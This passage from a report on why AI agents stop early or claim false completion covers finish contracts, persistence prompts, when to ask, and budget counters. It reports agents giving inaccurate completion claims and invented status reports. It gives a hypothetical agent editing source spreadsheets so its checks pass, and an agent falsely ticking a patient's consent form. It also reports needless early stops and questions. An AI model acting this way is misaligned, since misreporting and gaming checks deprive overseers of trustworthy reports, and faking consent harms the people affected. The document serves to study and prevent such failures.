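The low telecom rate suggests that having someone who can check the result helps. In those tasks, the simulated customer can see whether the phone works, while in the airline and retail tasks only the agent can change the records. Advani doesn't claim that this is the cause, since there is only one such set of tasks, with 15 false claims. But Wang and colleagues describe a run that fits the idea. In a version of the telecom tasks without a customer, an agent measured a connection at 27.5 Mbps and declared the task done, although the connection needed to reach 200 Mbps.

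Li and colleagues use the narrowest measure, counting a "false finish" only when an agent ends the run itself after earning at least 75% of the credit but not enough to pass. They found 14 among the 124 failed runs that agents had ended. In one, Kimi K2.7 Code stopped with 92% of the credit. Half of the 14 come from the one task on which seven models stopped, and its instructions may be at fault. The threshold also excludes worse cases. Kimi K2.6 had earned only 11% of the credit on average when it ended a failed run. Those runs were also false completions if it reported the tasks as done, but we can't tell from the scores whether it did.

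### Lists that start as "failing"

Maxim AI's *The Discipline Layer* summarises Anthropic's 2025 method for keeping agents from treating long software projects as finished too early. An initial agent writes no application code. It turns the request into a data file of specific features, all initially marked as failing, and sets up version control and a progress log. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the file listed more than 200 features. Later agents work through the features one at a time. A new agent that finds 60 working features can't easily mistake the project for finished, because the file still lists 140 as failing.

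The list works only if agents can't shorten it. JR Academy's table of common failures and remedies specifies an "immutable" list, which the harness can enforce by letting agents change a feature's status but not its description. The table also specifies that each entry describe a complete user action. Otherwise, an agent can pass tests of individual pieces of code while a user still can't, say, log in and send a message.

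An agent can still wrongly mark a listed feature complete. According to the notes on Anthropic's post, agents often marked features complete without testing them from end to end. If an agent wrongly passes just 1% of features, independently of one another, a list of 200 will contain two false passes on average and has only a 13% chance of containing none. The harness should therefore run any test that can be automated and set the feature's status itself. This doesn't help with features that the initial agent forgot to list.

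Asking the agent for a completion tag and letting the harness act on it would take fewer resources, but Wang and colleagues found problems with this too. Four of the eleven models they ran on the full telecom set usually omitted the tag. In a separate test with eight models, the task completion rate was 13 percentage points lower with a harness that relied on such tags than with one that stopped at a message without a tool call. Missing tags ended 22.7% of the runs, while premature claims of completion ended only 1.6%. The agents also had different instructions in the two versions, so the tag rule may not account for the whole difference.

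### Finish contracts and separate evaluators

Anthropic's 2026 harness divides the work among three agents. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator builds the application in sprints of one feature each, and an evaluator tests it. Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on what Anthropic calls a sprint contract. The contract for one sprint, on a level editor for video games, had 27 criteria.

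The generator then builds the feature, and the evaluator uses the running application as a person would, clicking through pages and checking the database. It scores product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score falls below its threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a description of the faults.

Anthropic compared this harness with a single agent, both using Opus 4.5, on a one-sentence request for a program to make retro video games. The single agent produced an application that looked plausible, but the game characters did not respond to input. The harness cost more than 20 times as much and produced a game that the engineer could play, though it had some faulty physics and a wall that blocked the way.

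That figure includes more than the cost of checking. The planner had expanded the request to 16 features over ten sprints, including music and sound effects, so much of the money paid for a larger product. The comparison also had only one run of each kind, and the engineer who built the harness judged the results. Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 accounts are engineering reports, not controlled trials. They are good evidence that the procedures can work and that certain faults occur, but poor evidence of how much each part contributes.

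The evaluator was too lenient at first. It found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed unusual cases. The engineer spent several rounds reading its logs, looking for verdicts that seemed wrong, and revising its instructions. Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work. Even the final evaluator missed faults in features buried deep in the application.

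Advani's tests of language-model judges suggest that an evaluator should not rely on reading the transcript. Five models tried to tell false successes from true ones. The best had an AUROC of 0.64, meaning it had a 64% chance of rating a random false success as more suspicious than a random true one, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving it the full task specification did not help. The judges tended to take confident closing language as a sign of success. All five models dated from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

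A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. The 10% of runs it ranked as most suspicious included 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the runs it flagged were false alarms, and it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline tasks and used it on retail ones, or the reverse. It is useful for choosing which runs a person should read. Anthropic's evaluator has better evidence because it operates the application itself.

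A stronger model may not need the evaluator. When Anthropic moved to Opus 4.6, it dropped the sprints and had the evaluator test only at the end. The evaluator was overhead on tasks that Opus 4.6 could handle reliably alone, but it still helped on harder ones. In a four-hour, $124 run to build a music production program, it reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and in the next round it found that the recording button captured no sound. Anthropic's first attempt to simplify the harness removed too much at once. Performance fell, and it was hard to tell which part had mattered, so the engineer began removing one part at a time. Anyone who inherits such a harness can do the same with each new model.

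### From a vague request to five conditions

Suppose a company asks an agent to "move our customer records into the new database". The records fill 48,210 rows across 12 spreadsheets. Before work starts, the company and the agent could agree on five conditions that define "done".

| Finish condition | False completion that it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Imported rows and rejected rows add up to 48,210 | The agent imports 11 of the 12 files and reports that it has moved everything |
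| 2. Every field of every imported row has the same value as in the spreadsheet | The rows are there, but some of their contents are blank or in the wrong column |
| 3. At most 1% of rows are rejected, each with a reason | The agent rejects a whole difficult file and calls the job done |
| 4. The staff search page finds 20 chosen customers | The data is in the database, but the staff can't find it |
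| 5. The spreadsheets are identical to a copy made before the run | The agent edits the spreadsheets so that the other checks pass |

Suppose the last spreadsheet has 4,100 rows with dates in an unusual format, and the import fails on it. If the agent claims success anyway, the total is 44,110 and condition 1 fails. If it moves the 4,100 rows to the reject list, the total is right, but 8.5% of rows are rejected and condition 3 fails. If it imports the rows with blank dates, condition 2 fails. If it also blanks the dates in the spreadsheet, the imported records match the spreadsheet again, but condition 5 fails. If it reads the dates correctly but the search page still uses the old records, condition 4 fails.

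The agent should not be able to edit the checks or the reference copy, and the harness should run all five checks whenever the agent reports that it has finished. Conditions 1, 2, 3 and 5 need only a short script. Condition 4 takes longer to check because something has to operate the page, so the harness checks only a sample of customers. A random sample of 20 would miss a fault that affects 1% of customers about 82% of the time. Deliberately choosing customers with unusual records, such as those with accented names or no phone number, works better.

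These conditions catch only the failures that somebody thought of. If a customer appears in two of the spreadsheets, the agent can pass all five checks and leave that customer in the database twice.

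## Instructions to keep working, and when an agent should ask first

The five conditions for the customer database would catch a false claim of success, but they wouldn't keep the agent from importing one spreadsheet and then asking whether to import the other eleven. The cheapest thing to try is a written instruction to keep working. For this job it could read:

> Keep working until all five finish conditions pass. Don't end your turn with a plan or an offer to continue. If something is unclear, choose the most reasonable reading, write it down and carry on. Ask before you delete anything or contact a customer.

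The instruction covers when the agent may end its turn, what it should do when it is unsure, what counts as finished and which actions need permission. An agent can follow any one of these parts perfectly and still stop early because another is missing.

### What each part changes

The instruction not to end the turn is meant to stop an agent from stating a plan or promise instead of acting on it. In a harness like Codex's, "I'll now import the second file" ends the turn if no tool call comes with it. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* (April 2025) includes a sample prompt that tells the agent to actually make any tool call it announces. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, the later model Fable 5 (2026) still occasionally announces a command deep into a long session and then stops without running it. For unattended runs, Anthropic suggests reminding the agent to reread its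 last paragraph before ending the turn and, if that paragraph is a plan, a question or a promise, to do the work now. These instructions don't help when an agent wrongly treats its task as finished.

Telling an agent to continue under uncertainty makes it guess where it would otherwise ask. A sample prompt in OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* tells the agent never to hand back to the user because it is uncertain, but to act on the most reasonable assumption and record it. OpenAI's reason is that the agent "can always adjust later", which is true of most code but not of a sent email. An unrecorded wrong guess could also go unnoticed in 48,000 rows of data for months, while a user who reads "I took 03/04 to mean 3 April" can spot the mistake at once.

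The definition of "finished" replaces the agent's own opinion of when a request is resolved. In a customer service example from OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5*, the agent must decide eligibility from the policy and the account data, complete any permitted action before replying, and list in its answer what it did and what blocked it. A definition like this also sets a stopping point, so it can prevent needless work as well as early stops. For coding, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.1* recommends a to-do list on which the agent must mark every item as completed or cancelled before it ends its turn, with a reason for each cancellation. The agent can still give up on an item, but a reviewer can see that it did.

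Rules about when to ask permission limit the other parts of the instructions. In its GPT-5 guide, OpenAI suggests that developers set a different threshold for asking the user for each tool. A shopping agent should ask readily before paying but almost never before searching, and a coding agent should ask more readily before deleting a file than before searching one.

Instructions to keep working and instructions to ask first can contradict each other. An agent told never to hand back control and to ask before deleting can't obey both when it is unsure about a deletion. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 tended to follow whichever conflicting instruction came later in the prompt, and says that GPT-5 uses reasoning tokens trying to reconcile them. Writing the exception into the rule itself is safer, as in "don't hand back control, except to ask before deleting anything".

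The instruction should also let the agent stop and report what is blocking it. If an agent may end its turn only when the problem is solved, and it can't solve the problem, it can only use up the budget, disobey or claim success. Anthropic also suggests telling Fable 5 to check each claim in a progress report against the result of a tool call. Anthropic reports that this nearly eliminated invented status reports in its tests, even on tasks designed to provoke them, but gives no figures. A similar requirement didn't prevent false claims in BABA-Bench, so the effect may depend on the model or the exact wording.

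### The 20% gain with GPT-4.1

The best-known result for persistence prompts comes from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 guide. OpenAI added three reminders to the agent's instructions: to keep going "until the user's query is completely resolved", to read files with its tools rather than guess at their contents, and to plan before each tool call and reflect on the result. Together they raised OpenAI's internal score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source software projects, by "close to 20%".

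The guide doesn't specify whether this means 20 percentage points or a fifth of the earlier score. OpenAI's best result with GPT-4.1 was 55%. If that was the score with the reminders, the score without them would have been 35% if the gain was 20 points, or about 46% if it was a fifth of the earlier score, which is a gain of only 9 points. These estimates are rough because the 55% came from a much longer prompt with an eight-step workflow and repeated instructions to test the code.

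The result also doesn't show how much the persistence reminder contributed. OpenAI separately reports that inducing explicit planning raised the pass rate by 4%, and the unit is ambiguous here too. Subtracting that from 20 doesn't isolate the effect of persistence, because the remainder includes the effect of the tool reminder, and the reminders may work better together than alone. The tool reminder may also keep an agent working longer, since reading the relevant files gives it more to do before it stops. To measure the effect of the persistence reminder, an evaluator would have to run the same tasks several times with all three reminders and again without that one.

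The guide gives only one example of the prompt at work. OpenAI gave GPT-4.1 a bug report containing little more than the misspelt word "Typerror". The model replied that this was too vague to start debugging and listed what it needed to know, as if it were about to hand the task back to the user. But in the same response it called a tool to list the project's files, so the turn continued. OpenAI doesn't show what the model did without the reminders.

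GPT-4.1 was not a reasoning model, so it didn't work through a problem in hidden text before answering. Its prompting guide is now mostly of historical interest, but people still copy its persistence line into prompts for models that behave quite differently.

### More eagerness, then restraint, then more again

With GPT-5, later in 2025, OpenAI published prompts for making an agent either less or more eager to keep working. To make it less eager, a developer could lower the reasoning setting, tell the agent to stop searching once it could name the exact content to change, or cap it at two tool calls. OpenAI also suggested a clause that lets the agent answer "even if it might not be fully correct". To make it more eager, the developer could raise the reasoning setting and tell the agent never to hand the task back. An evaluator who borrows a harness should therefore read its standing instructions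 first, because an agent capped at two tool calls stops early because it was told to.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, tested GPT-5 before its release and found that the model sometimes interrupted longer tasks by asking for clarification or next steps before acting. Cursor reduced these interruptions by explaining that edits would appear as proposals the user could reject, so the model should make a change first and then ask whether to keep it. A general instruction to be "THOROUGH" and get the full picture had worked with older models but backfired with GPT-5, which already gathered plenty of context. On small tasks, the instruction made it search repeatedly for things it already knew.

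OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.1 might end long tasks before reaching a complete solution, and called this behaviour "promptable". It suggested instructing the agent to carry a change through implementation and testing within the current turn. The suggested prompt also says that if the user asks whether to do something and the agent's answer is yes, the agent should go ahead and do it. This is risky because a user who asks "should we drop the old customer table?" may only want an opinion.

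OpenAI's guidance for GPT-5.5, available by 25 April 2026 (Willison, *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, 2026), shifted the emphasis to when an agent should stop. After each result, the agent should check whether it can now answer the core request. OpenAI also advises developers to reserve words such as "always" and "never" for rules without exceptions, and to write decision rules for matters of judgement, including when to ask a question and when to keep trying. The GPT-5 prompt's instruction to "never stop or hand back" goes against that advice.

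OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* discusses persistence mainly as a reason to set limits. It says the model can be "proactive and persistent" and recommends a short policy. If the user asks for an explanation or a review, the agent should report and change nothing, which reverses the GPT-5.1 line about treating a question as an order. If the user asks for a fix, the agent should make the local changes and test them without asking. It should ask for confirmation before making purchases, taking destructive actions, changing outside systems or significantly expanding the task. OpenAI also warns that repeating phrases like "ask first" can cause unnecessary requests for approval, so a developer who repeats the rule out of caution may cause the pauses that persistence prompts are meant to prevent.

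GPT-5.6 Sol is also the model that stopped after 11 of 81 pages in SkillHorizon, though it did much better in Codex. A model that its developer describes as persistent may still stop early in some harnesses, so its runs need checking in the harness where it will be used.

OpenAI again recommends prompting for persistence with the GPT-6 models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result, and it may stop where the user expects it to make a reasonable assumption. OpenAI presents the extra questions as part of a design meant to make the model a better collaborator. The guide's suggested prompts tell the agent to treat "can you..." and "help me..." as requests for action, and not to settle for a partial solution to save time or tokens. According to *Using GPT-6.2*, the newest of these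 guides, GPT-6.2 Astra may also propose a next step and wait when the user's intent is unclear. The recommended prompt tells it to take that step if it has authorisation. The prompt allows it to stop and ask if the scope of the task changes significantly, if something concrete blocks it, if a decision belongs to the user, or before it does something destructive or irreversible.

OpenAI still asks for persistence, but it now lists exceptions that the short GPT-4.1 reminder lacked. Anthropic similarly provides instructions against both stopping too early and doing too much. Fable 5 sometimes pauses for permission when it already has enough to proceed, and it sometimes does things nobody requested, such as drafting an email or making backup copies of code. Anthropic's general guide, *Prompting best practices*, offers one sample prompt that makes Claude act by default and another that makes it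 hold back until the user clearly asks for changes. The wording of the request also matters. Claude may offer only suggestions when asked "Can you suggest some changes", but it makes the changes when told "change this function".

The advice also goes out of date quickly. For Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic recommends toning down emphatic orders to use tools, because wording that older models needed can make these models overuse them. For models like Opus 5 and Fable 5, it removed over 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. OpenAI found that leaner prompts for GPT-5.6 improved scores in a sample of internal coding runs by roughly 10–15% and cut tokens by 41–66%. Early stopping hasn't disappeared, though. Anthropic's index of guides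 lists early stopping on long agent prompts among the differences between the small model Haiku 5.5 and its predecessor.

An agent's standing instructions may also include text that the evaluator didn't write. Unclear or conflicting guidance in a "skill", a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work, can make GPT-6 Astra pause. OpenAI suggests telling the agent to name the file and quote the line whenever a skill causes it to pause or leave work unfinished. The agent's account could be wrong, but the evaluator can check it by confirming that the line exists, deleting it, and running the task again.

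These guides are developers' descriptions of their own products. Anthropic calls early stopping in Fable 5 "rare" and OpenAI calls Astra "more likely" to ask, but neither gives the rates an evaluator would want. The suggested prompts are worth testing, but the guides don't report how many more tasks an agent finishes with them.

### Reasoning effort

Reasoning effort is a setting that the harness sends with each request, usually a level such as "low", "medium" or "high". In OpenAI's models, it controls how many tokens the model spends on reasoning before it responds. OpenAI says that in GPT-5 it also affects how readily the model calls tools. Raising the level can therefore reduce early stops. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5's "minimal" level sometimes caused runs to end prematurely. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI says higher effort can help the model persist through the final checks on long tasks.

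A written instruction can specify that the job covers 12 spreadsheets or that payments need approval, which an effort setting can't. But an instruction to check every row may achieve little if the model doesn't reason enough to notice errors. The effects of instructions and effort settings overlap somewhat. OpenAI found that, with GPT-5.1's reasoning switched off, telling the model to think carefully about which functions to call could improve accuracy.

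Higher effort can make results worse when a task has no clear stopping point. OpenAI warns that GPT-5.5 may overthink and search unnecessarily at higher effort if a task has conflicting instructions, weak stopping criteria or open-ended access to tools. Fable 5 can also deliberate longer than routine work requires.

As a rule of thumb, Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* recommends a more capable model if Claude had all the relevant context, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong. It recommends higher effort if Claude skipped a file, didn't run the tests or stopped partway through reorganising the code. This is a sensible first guess, but it can mislead when the agent skipped a file because a tool had cut off the list of files, much as truncated output misled an agent in *Agent in a Bottle*.

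Different default reasoning levels can distort a comparison between models. Reasoning is off by default in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, while GPT-5.5 defaults to "medium". Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* gives "high" as that model's default. An evaluator who upgrades from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 without changing the setting also switches on reasoning, and can't tell whether the new model or the reasoning caused a fall in early stops. Setting both to "medium" helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. The Chinese edition of Anthropic's guide, *為 Claude Fable 5.1 撰寫提示*, warns that the same level name doesn't correspond to the same amount of thinking in different models.

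The most informative small test varies the persistence instruction and the effort level separately. Suppose an agent finishes 40 of 100 tasks at medium effort without the instruction.

| | No persistence instruction | Persistence instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Medium effort | 40 | 58 |
| High effort | 55 | 60 |

In these invented results, either change alone recovers most of the tasks that the two recover together, so the evaluator would pick the cheaper one, probably the instruction. If the evaluator had compared only the bottom right cell with the top left, all 20 extra tasks would have seemed to require high effort.

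### Questions that nobody answers

In an unattended evaluation, an agent that ends its turn with a question usually fails, and the score doesn't show whether the question was good. The question was needless if the answer was in a file the agent could open, but sensible if the task had two reasonable readings and nothing in the environment settled which was right. In the second case, the evaluation partly measures how often the agent guesses the reading the grader expects.

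An evaluator can tell the agent that nobody will answer, as Anthropic's reminder for unattended runs does. This is fair to the agent and prevents many needless failures, but the test then no longer measures how often the agent would interrupt a user who is present. Someone choosing an agent for office work would want to know that. A simulated user lets the test keep measuring it, provided the simulation has the information needed to answer the agent's questions. However, a simulated user takes more work to build, and its mistakes affect the agent's score.

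Evaluators should at least count these endings separately. For each one, they can record whether the agent already had the information, whether it had permission for the next step, and how much work it could have done without an answer. They can also resume the run with the word "continue", which Anthropic reports is enough when Fable 5 pauses needlessly. If the agent then finishes the task without new information, it didn't need to ask.

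In real use, asking a question can save a lot of work. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) uses the word "unknowns" for the gaps between what a user wrote and what the work turns out to involve. Claude has to guess what the user wants at each unknown, and longer tasks bring more of them. If a task has 20 unknowns and the agent guesses each correctly 95% of the time, independently, it has only a 36% chance of getting all 20 right. Most wrong guesses will be trivial, but the agent should ask about the unknowns where a wrong guess would matter, ideally before it starts. For hard tasks, Anthropic recommends having Fable 5 work out the scope and ask its clarifying questions before it carries out the work.

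An agent can ask a question without ending its turn. With GPT-6.2, a developer can supply a tool that sends the user a question while the agent continues any work that doesn't depend on the answer. Anthropic describes a similar tool for showing the user a message mid-run, but says Fable 5 rarely uses it unless the standing instructions explain when to.

OpenAI's advice for GPT-6 Astra is to finish all the authorised work before asking for approval, so that the user approves a finished result. For example, the agent builds and tests a new web page, and the user only has to decide whether to publish it. This is usually better than asking for permission to begin. But reviewing a finished page takes longer than answering a question about it, and if the agent misunderstood the request, the work is wasted. The approach suits cases where the agent knows what the user wants and lacks only permission.

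### When to ask

Whether to ask depends on what a wrong guess would cost and what waiting would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, *C* the cost of a wrong guess, including the wasted work and the repair, and *W* the cost of waiting for an answer, including the user's time. Asking is worthwhile when

*pC* > *W*.

When the user is at the desk, waiting for an answer delays little work, so even a modest risk justifies a short question. If the user is asleep, waiting may lose a whole night's work. A mistake does more harm when the action can't be undone, and sometimes no later work can repair the damage. The agent can also make a mistake less likely by looking for evidence before it asks, or less harmful by working on a copy.

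These numbers are hard to estimate in the middle of a task, so a standing instruction needs something simpler.

| Next step | Somebody can answer | Nobody can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, and a wrong guess costs little | Proceed and record the assumption | Proceed and record the assumption |
| Possible to undo, but a wrong guess wastes a lot of work | Ask before starting | Look for evidence, begin with the work that every reading needs, then take the likeliest reading if waiting would cost more |
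| Impossible to undo, or affects other people | Prepare everything, then ask | Prepare everything, leave the step undone and report it |

If the user has already authorised the specific action, the agent doesn't need to ask again, even in the last row. But a general order to keep working doesn't authorise everything that might help. If someone's consent is missing, evidence can't replace it. In BABA-Bench, Opus 5 falsely ticked a patient's consent form, which let the task continue, but only the patient could give that consent.

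The agent that fixed three of ten failing tests and asked whether to fix the other seven the same way should continue without asking, whether or not the user is there. The user had requested all ten, the change is easy to reverse, and the tests will probably show within minutes if it is wrong. An evaluator can fairly count the unnecessary question as an early stop.

Suppose a company asks an agent to translate its product manual into Portuguese without specifying Brazil or Portugal. The translation will take six hours and cost $150, and the agent thinks Brazil is 70% likely. Guessing has an expected cost of 0.3 × $150 = $45, ignoring the lost time, while a minute of the user's attention costs perhaps $1, so the agent should ask if the user is at the desk. If the user has gone home, it should first look for evidence of which version the company wants. A price list in reais, the Brazilian currency,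 might cut the chance of error to 2% and the expected cost to $3, and then the agent should go ahead. If it finds nothing, it can still extract the text and list the technical terms, which both versions need. If the manual then has to go to the printer at 8 a.m. and missing the slot costs $500, the agent should translate for Brazil and put that assumption at the top of its report. If nobody needs the manual until next week, it should leave the question for the user and stop.

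The last case returns to the customer database. The agent has imported the records, all five conditions pass, and it notices that 312 customers have no postcode. It could write to them from the company's email account, but nobody asked it to, and it can't recall the emails once they're sent. It should draft the message, list the 312 customers and ask whether to send it. If the user is away, the draft can wait. The requested job is already finished, so a grader shouldn't count this question as an early stop, even though the agent's last message looks much like the one about the seven tests. If the company's request had included "email anyone whose details are incomplete", the agent would already have permission, and stopping at the draft would leave the task unfinished.

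## What agents know about their remaining context, tokens and time

An agent told to keep working still has to judge how much more it can do. For example, an agent with four hours to speed up a program has to compare the time left with the time the next improvement will need. It may stop too soon if it underestimates the time left, or run out of time partway through the improvement if it underestimates the time needed. The same applies to tokens and room in the context window.

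Raising an agent's limit is different from telling it about the limit or getting it to spend the budget well. The SkillHorizon runs showed that a higher limit does little for agents that rarely reach it. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's limit from 30 to 100 calls per tool on BrowseComp, a set of web-search questions, increased its average number of searches only from 13.8 to 14.2. By contrast, on the bug reports of SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Flash Preview averaged 46 calls when it was allowed 50, and raising the limit to 70 increased its success rate from 36.8% to 63.0%.

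A larger token allowance doesn't ensure good work either. In *Agent in a Bottle*, 48 of 60 runs scored clearly below the same model answering the items directly. When Sonthalia and colleagues substituted reruns that had no token cutoff, 47 still did.

### Context anxiety in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best-known case of an agent misjudging its budget concerns the context window. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that Anthropic's model, running in the company's coding agent Devin, began to summarise its progress and hurry to close out tasks as the window filled. When it seemed to expect the window to end soon, it took shortcuts or left work incomplete, even with plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained and stated these wrong estimates very precisely. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety", though the term needn't imply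 any feeling.

A reminder at the start of the prompt didn't keep the model from wrapping up early, so Cognition added another at the end. Cognition also switched on a test version of the model with a window of one million tokens but capped actual use at 200,000, and the model then worked normally.

The second remedy, the larger window, is better evidence of the cause, because a reminder not to wrap up might help an agent that stops early for any reason. The larger window changed only how much space there appeared to be, and the usable space stayed at 200,000 tokens. If the model had been unable to cope with that much text, it should have had the same trouble with either window, so a mistaken estimate of the remaining space is the most likely cause. This isn't proven, because Cognition gives no completion rates for the remedy, and the million-token version may have differed in other ways.

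The remedy also replaces one mistaken estimate with another. After using 190,000 tokens, an agent that believes it has a million expects to have 810,000 left, but it has only 10,000 before the cap. That is harmless if the harness compacts the conversation at the cap, as Devin's could. If the harness ends the run there instead, the agent would have no reason to save its work in time, and the limit would cut off runs that the agent would otherwise have stopped early.

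Anthropic saw the same behaviour in Sonnet 4.5 and added context resets to its harness. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the behaviour was gone when the company ran Opus 4.5 in that harness, and the resets had become "dead weight". A remedy for one model may therefore do nothing for another, though this comparison doesn't show what removed the behaviour, because Opus and Sonnet are different lines of models. Before copying a remedy, an evaluator can ask the agent at several points how much context it has left and compare the answers with the harness's count. If the answers are right and the agent still wraps up early, a wrong estimate of its remaining context isn't the cause.

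Accurate information about context can also help an agent that has been trained to use it. In *ContextBudget*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained search agents to manage their own history. Before the agent sees a new web page, the harness shows it how much room is left and how long the page is. If 5,000 tokens are free and the page is 8,000 tokens long, the agent has to free at least 3,000 first. It can compress none, some or all of its history, and in training it earned no reward if it ever exceeded the limit. On the most complex tasks, Zhang and colleagues report more than 1.6 times the performance of strong alternatives. Because the agents had both the information and the training, this result doesn't show how the information alone would affect an untrained agent.

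### Counters that made no difference

The obvious way to correct an agent's wrong estimate is to show it the right number. Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* reports an attempt to reduce agents' token use this way. (Ramp sells software for controlling company spending, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.) GPT-5.4 worked on SWE-bench Verified in mini-swe-agent, a minimal harness that offers only a command line. Each task began with a budget of 50,000 tokens. A live counter showed the tokens used and remaining, with a warning that exceeding the budget would fail the task.

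Across more than 14,000 messages from several model families, no agent mentioned the budget. The only model Ramp names is GPT-5.4, the coding agent. Ramp reports no meaningful change in success rate, spending or number of turns, but doesn't publish those figures. The unchanged spending matters more than the lack of mentions, since an agent could respond to the budget without mentioning it.

Ramp then graded the agent on how few tokens it used, which also had no visible effect. It added a tool for requesting more budget, and the agent never called it in over 5,000 turns. Finally, it made the agent choose whether to continue or end the work when it reached the limit. The agent chose to continue 97% of the time when that was the default, and 79% of the time when the prompt presented both choices neutrally.

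A separate model did little better at making this decision. Ramp collected 100 runs that had reached the limit, half of which would succeed with more tokens. A controller model saw the task, the files changed, the commands run and the tests, then chose whether to continue the run. It earned 1 point for continuing a run that succeeded, 0 for continuing one that failed, and ½ for stopping, so it should continue whenever the chance of success exceeded 50%. The six models tested as controllers chose correctly 49% to 67% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. Given the true chance of success for each task, all six were right every time, so their errors came from misjudging that chance from the workspace.

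Ramp describes four of the six as approving almost every request, but its accuracy figures imply that each of them approved between 53% and 59%. They are therefore better described as poor at telling which requests to approve than as optimistic.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a token limit separately from the effect of telling the model about it. In the main test, a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, tried to repair 136 short faulty functions, four times in each condition. The model submitted a complete program each turn and was told only how many hidden tests the program had passed. The limit of 1,532 tokens allowed about two attempts.

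| Limit enforced? | Sentence added to the prompt | Runs that fixed the function | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| No | States a budget of 1,532 tokens | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Yes | None | 53.5% | 630 |
| Yes | States a budget of 1,532 tokens | 57.9% | 609 |
| Yes | Neutral remark about the evaluation | 60.7% | 602 |

Under the enforced limit, announcing the budget showed no clear benefit over a neutral sentence of similar length. The difference was −2.8 points, with a 95% interval from −6.2 to +0.7. Compared with no sentence, the announcement seemed to add 4.4 points, but the neutral sentence added 7.2. A countdown after every turn did no better than a neutral line, at 58.0% against 58.7%.

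Nobody knows why the neutral sentence helped. Nabi and colleagues tried only one, and it described the task as part of a batch of automated evaluations, a detail that may have had its own effect. Even so, testing a budget message against an empty prompt risks crediting the budget with an effect that other text would also have had.

In the second row, stating the limit without enforcing it had little effect. The model was told it had 1,532 tokens in total and used six times as many. An agent with only two attempts has almost nothing to plan, so these results don't show whether a counter helps over hundreds of tool calls.

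### Counters that helped

The Budget Tracker in *Budget-Aware Tool Use* adds a line after each tool result showing how many calls the agent has used and how many are left. On SWE-bench Verified, in the same harness that Ramp used, it raised Gemini 3 Flash Preview's success rate from 36.8% to 55.4% with a limit of 50 calls, and from 63.0% to 70.0% with a limit of 70. In simulated retail customer service with at most 10 calls, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 47.8% to 55.5%. Gains on web search were smaller, at 1.0 to 2.6 points across three models and three sets of questions.

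The coding result appears to contradict Ramp's, but the two counters differed in at least two ways besides the model. One difference is that they counted different units, tool calls and tokens. An agent with eight tool calls left can plan eight actions, but an agent with 8,000 tokens left doesn't know how many its next stretch of reasoning will use. For the same reason, Nabi and colleagues suggest that a limit on actions may be easier to use than a limit on tokens.

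The other is advice on what to do at each level of remaining budget, which comes with the tracker. In the web search version, an agent with at least 70% left should send three to five varied queries at once. Between 30% and 70%, it should send two or three more precise ones, and below 30% a single focused query. Below 10%, it should search only if absolutely essential. The coding version adapts the same prompt to the command line. Ramp's counter included a warning about the penalty for overspending but no such plan. General advice may not be enough, since telling Nabi and colleagues' model to "Plan your work and stay within this budget" didn't help.

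Neither the tracker experiments nor Ramp's included a neutral message for comparison. The 18.6-point gain in coding is much larger than the 7.2 points that Nabi and colleagues got from a neutral sentence, but subtracting one from the other would be meaningless because they used a different model and much smaller tasks. To find out what produces the gains, an evaluator could give one model a limit in tokens or in calls, with and without the advice, and add a condition with a neutral message of the same length.

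The tracker didn't make the coding agent work longer. With a limit of 50, the agent averaged 46.0 calls without the tracker and 45.7 with it. The agent probably used its calls better with the tracker, finishing a patch sooner, before the limit cut it off, but the average number of calls doesn't measure that. On BrowseComp, the agent without the tracker tended to stop with most of its calls unused, and adding the tracker let accuracy keep rising as the limit grew. A tracker can help an agent that uses too many calls or one that stops early, and the change in calls used helps to show which problem the agent had.

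### Estimating the tokens a task still needs

To judge whether its remaining budget is enough, an agent must also know how much more it will need. To measure whether agents know this, *BAGEN* first recorded complete runs without a budget. It then replayed each run up to a given turn and asked the same model either to estimate a range for how much more it would use or to say that the task was impossible. The tasks were solving box-pushing puzzles, searching the web, repairing software and managing a simulated warehouse.

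For runs that succeeded, the score for a range was

S = max(0, 1 − w/R) if the range contained R, and 0 otherwise,

where *R* is the amount the run went on to use and *w* is the width of the range. If a run used another 10,000 tokens, an estimate of 8,000 to 12,000 would score 0.6. An estimate of 11,000 to 12,000 would score 0 because it misses, and one of 1,000 to 20,000 would score 0 because it is too wide to be useful.

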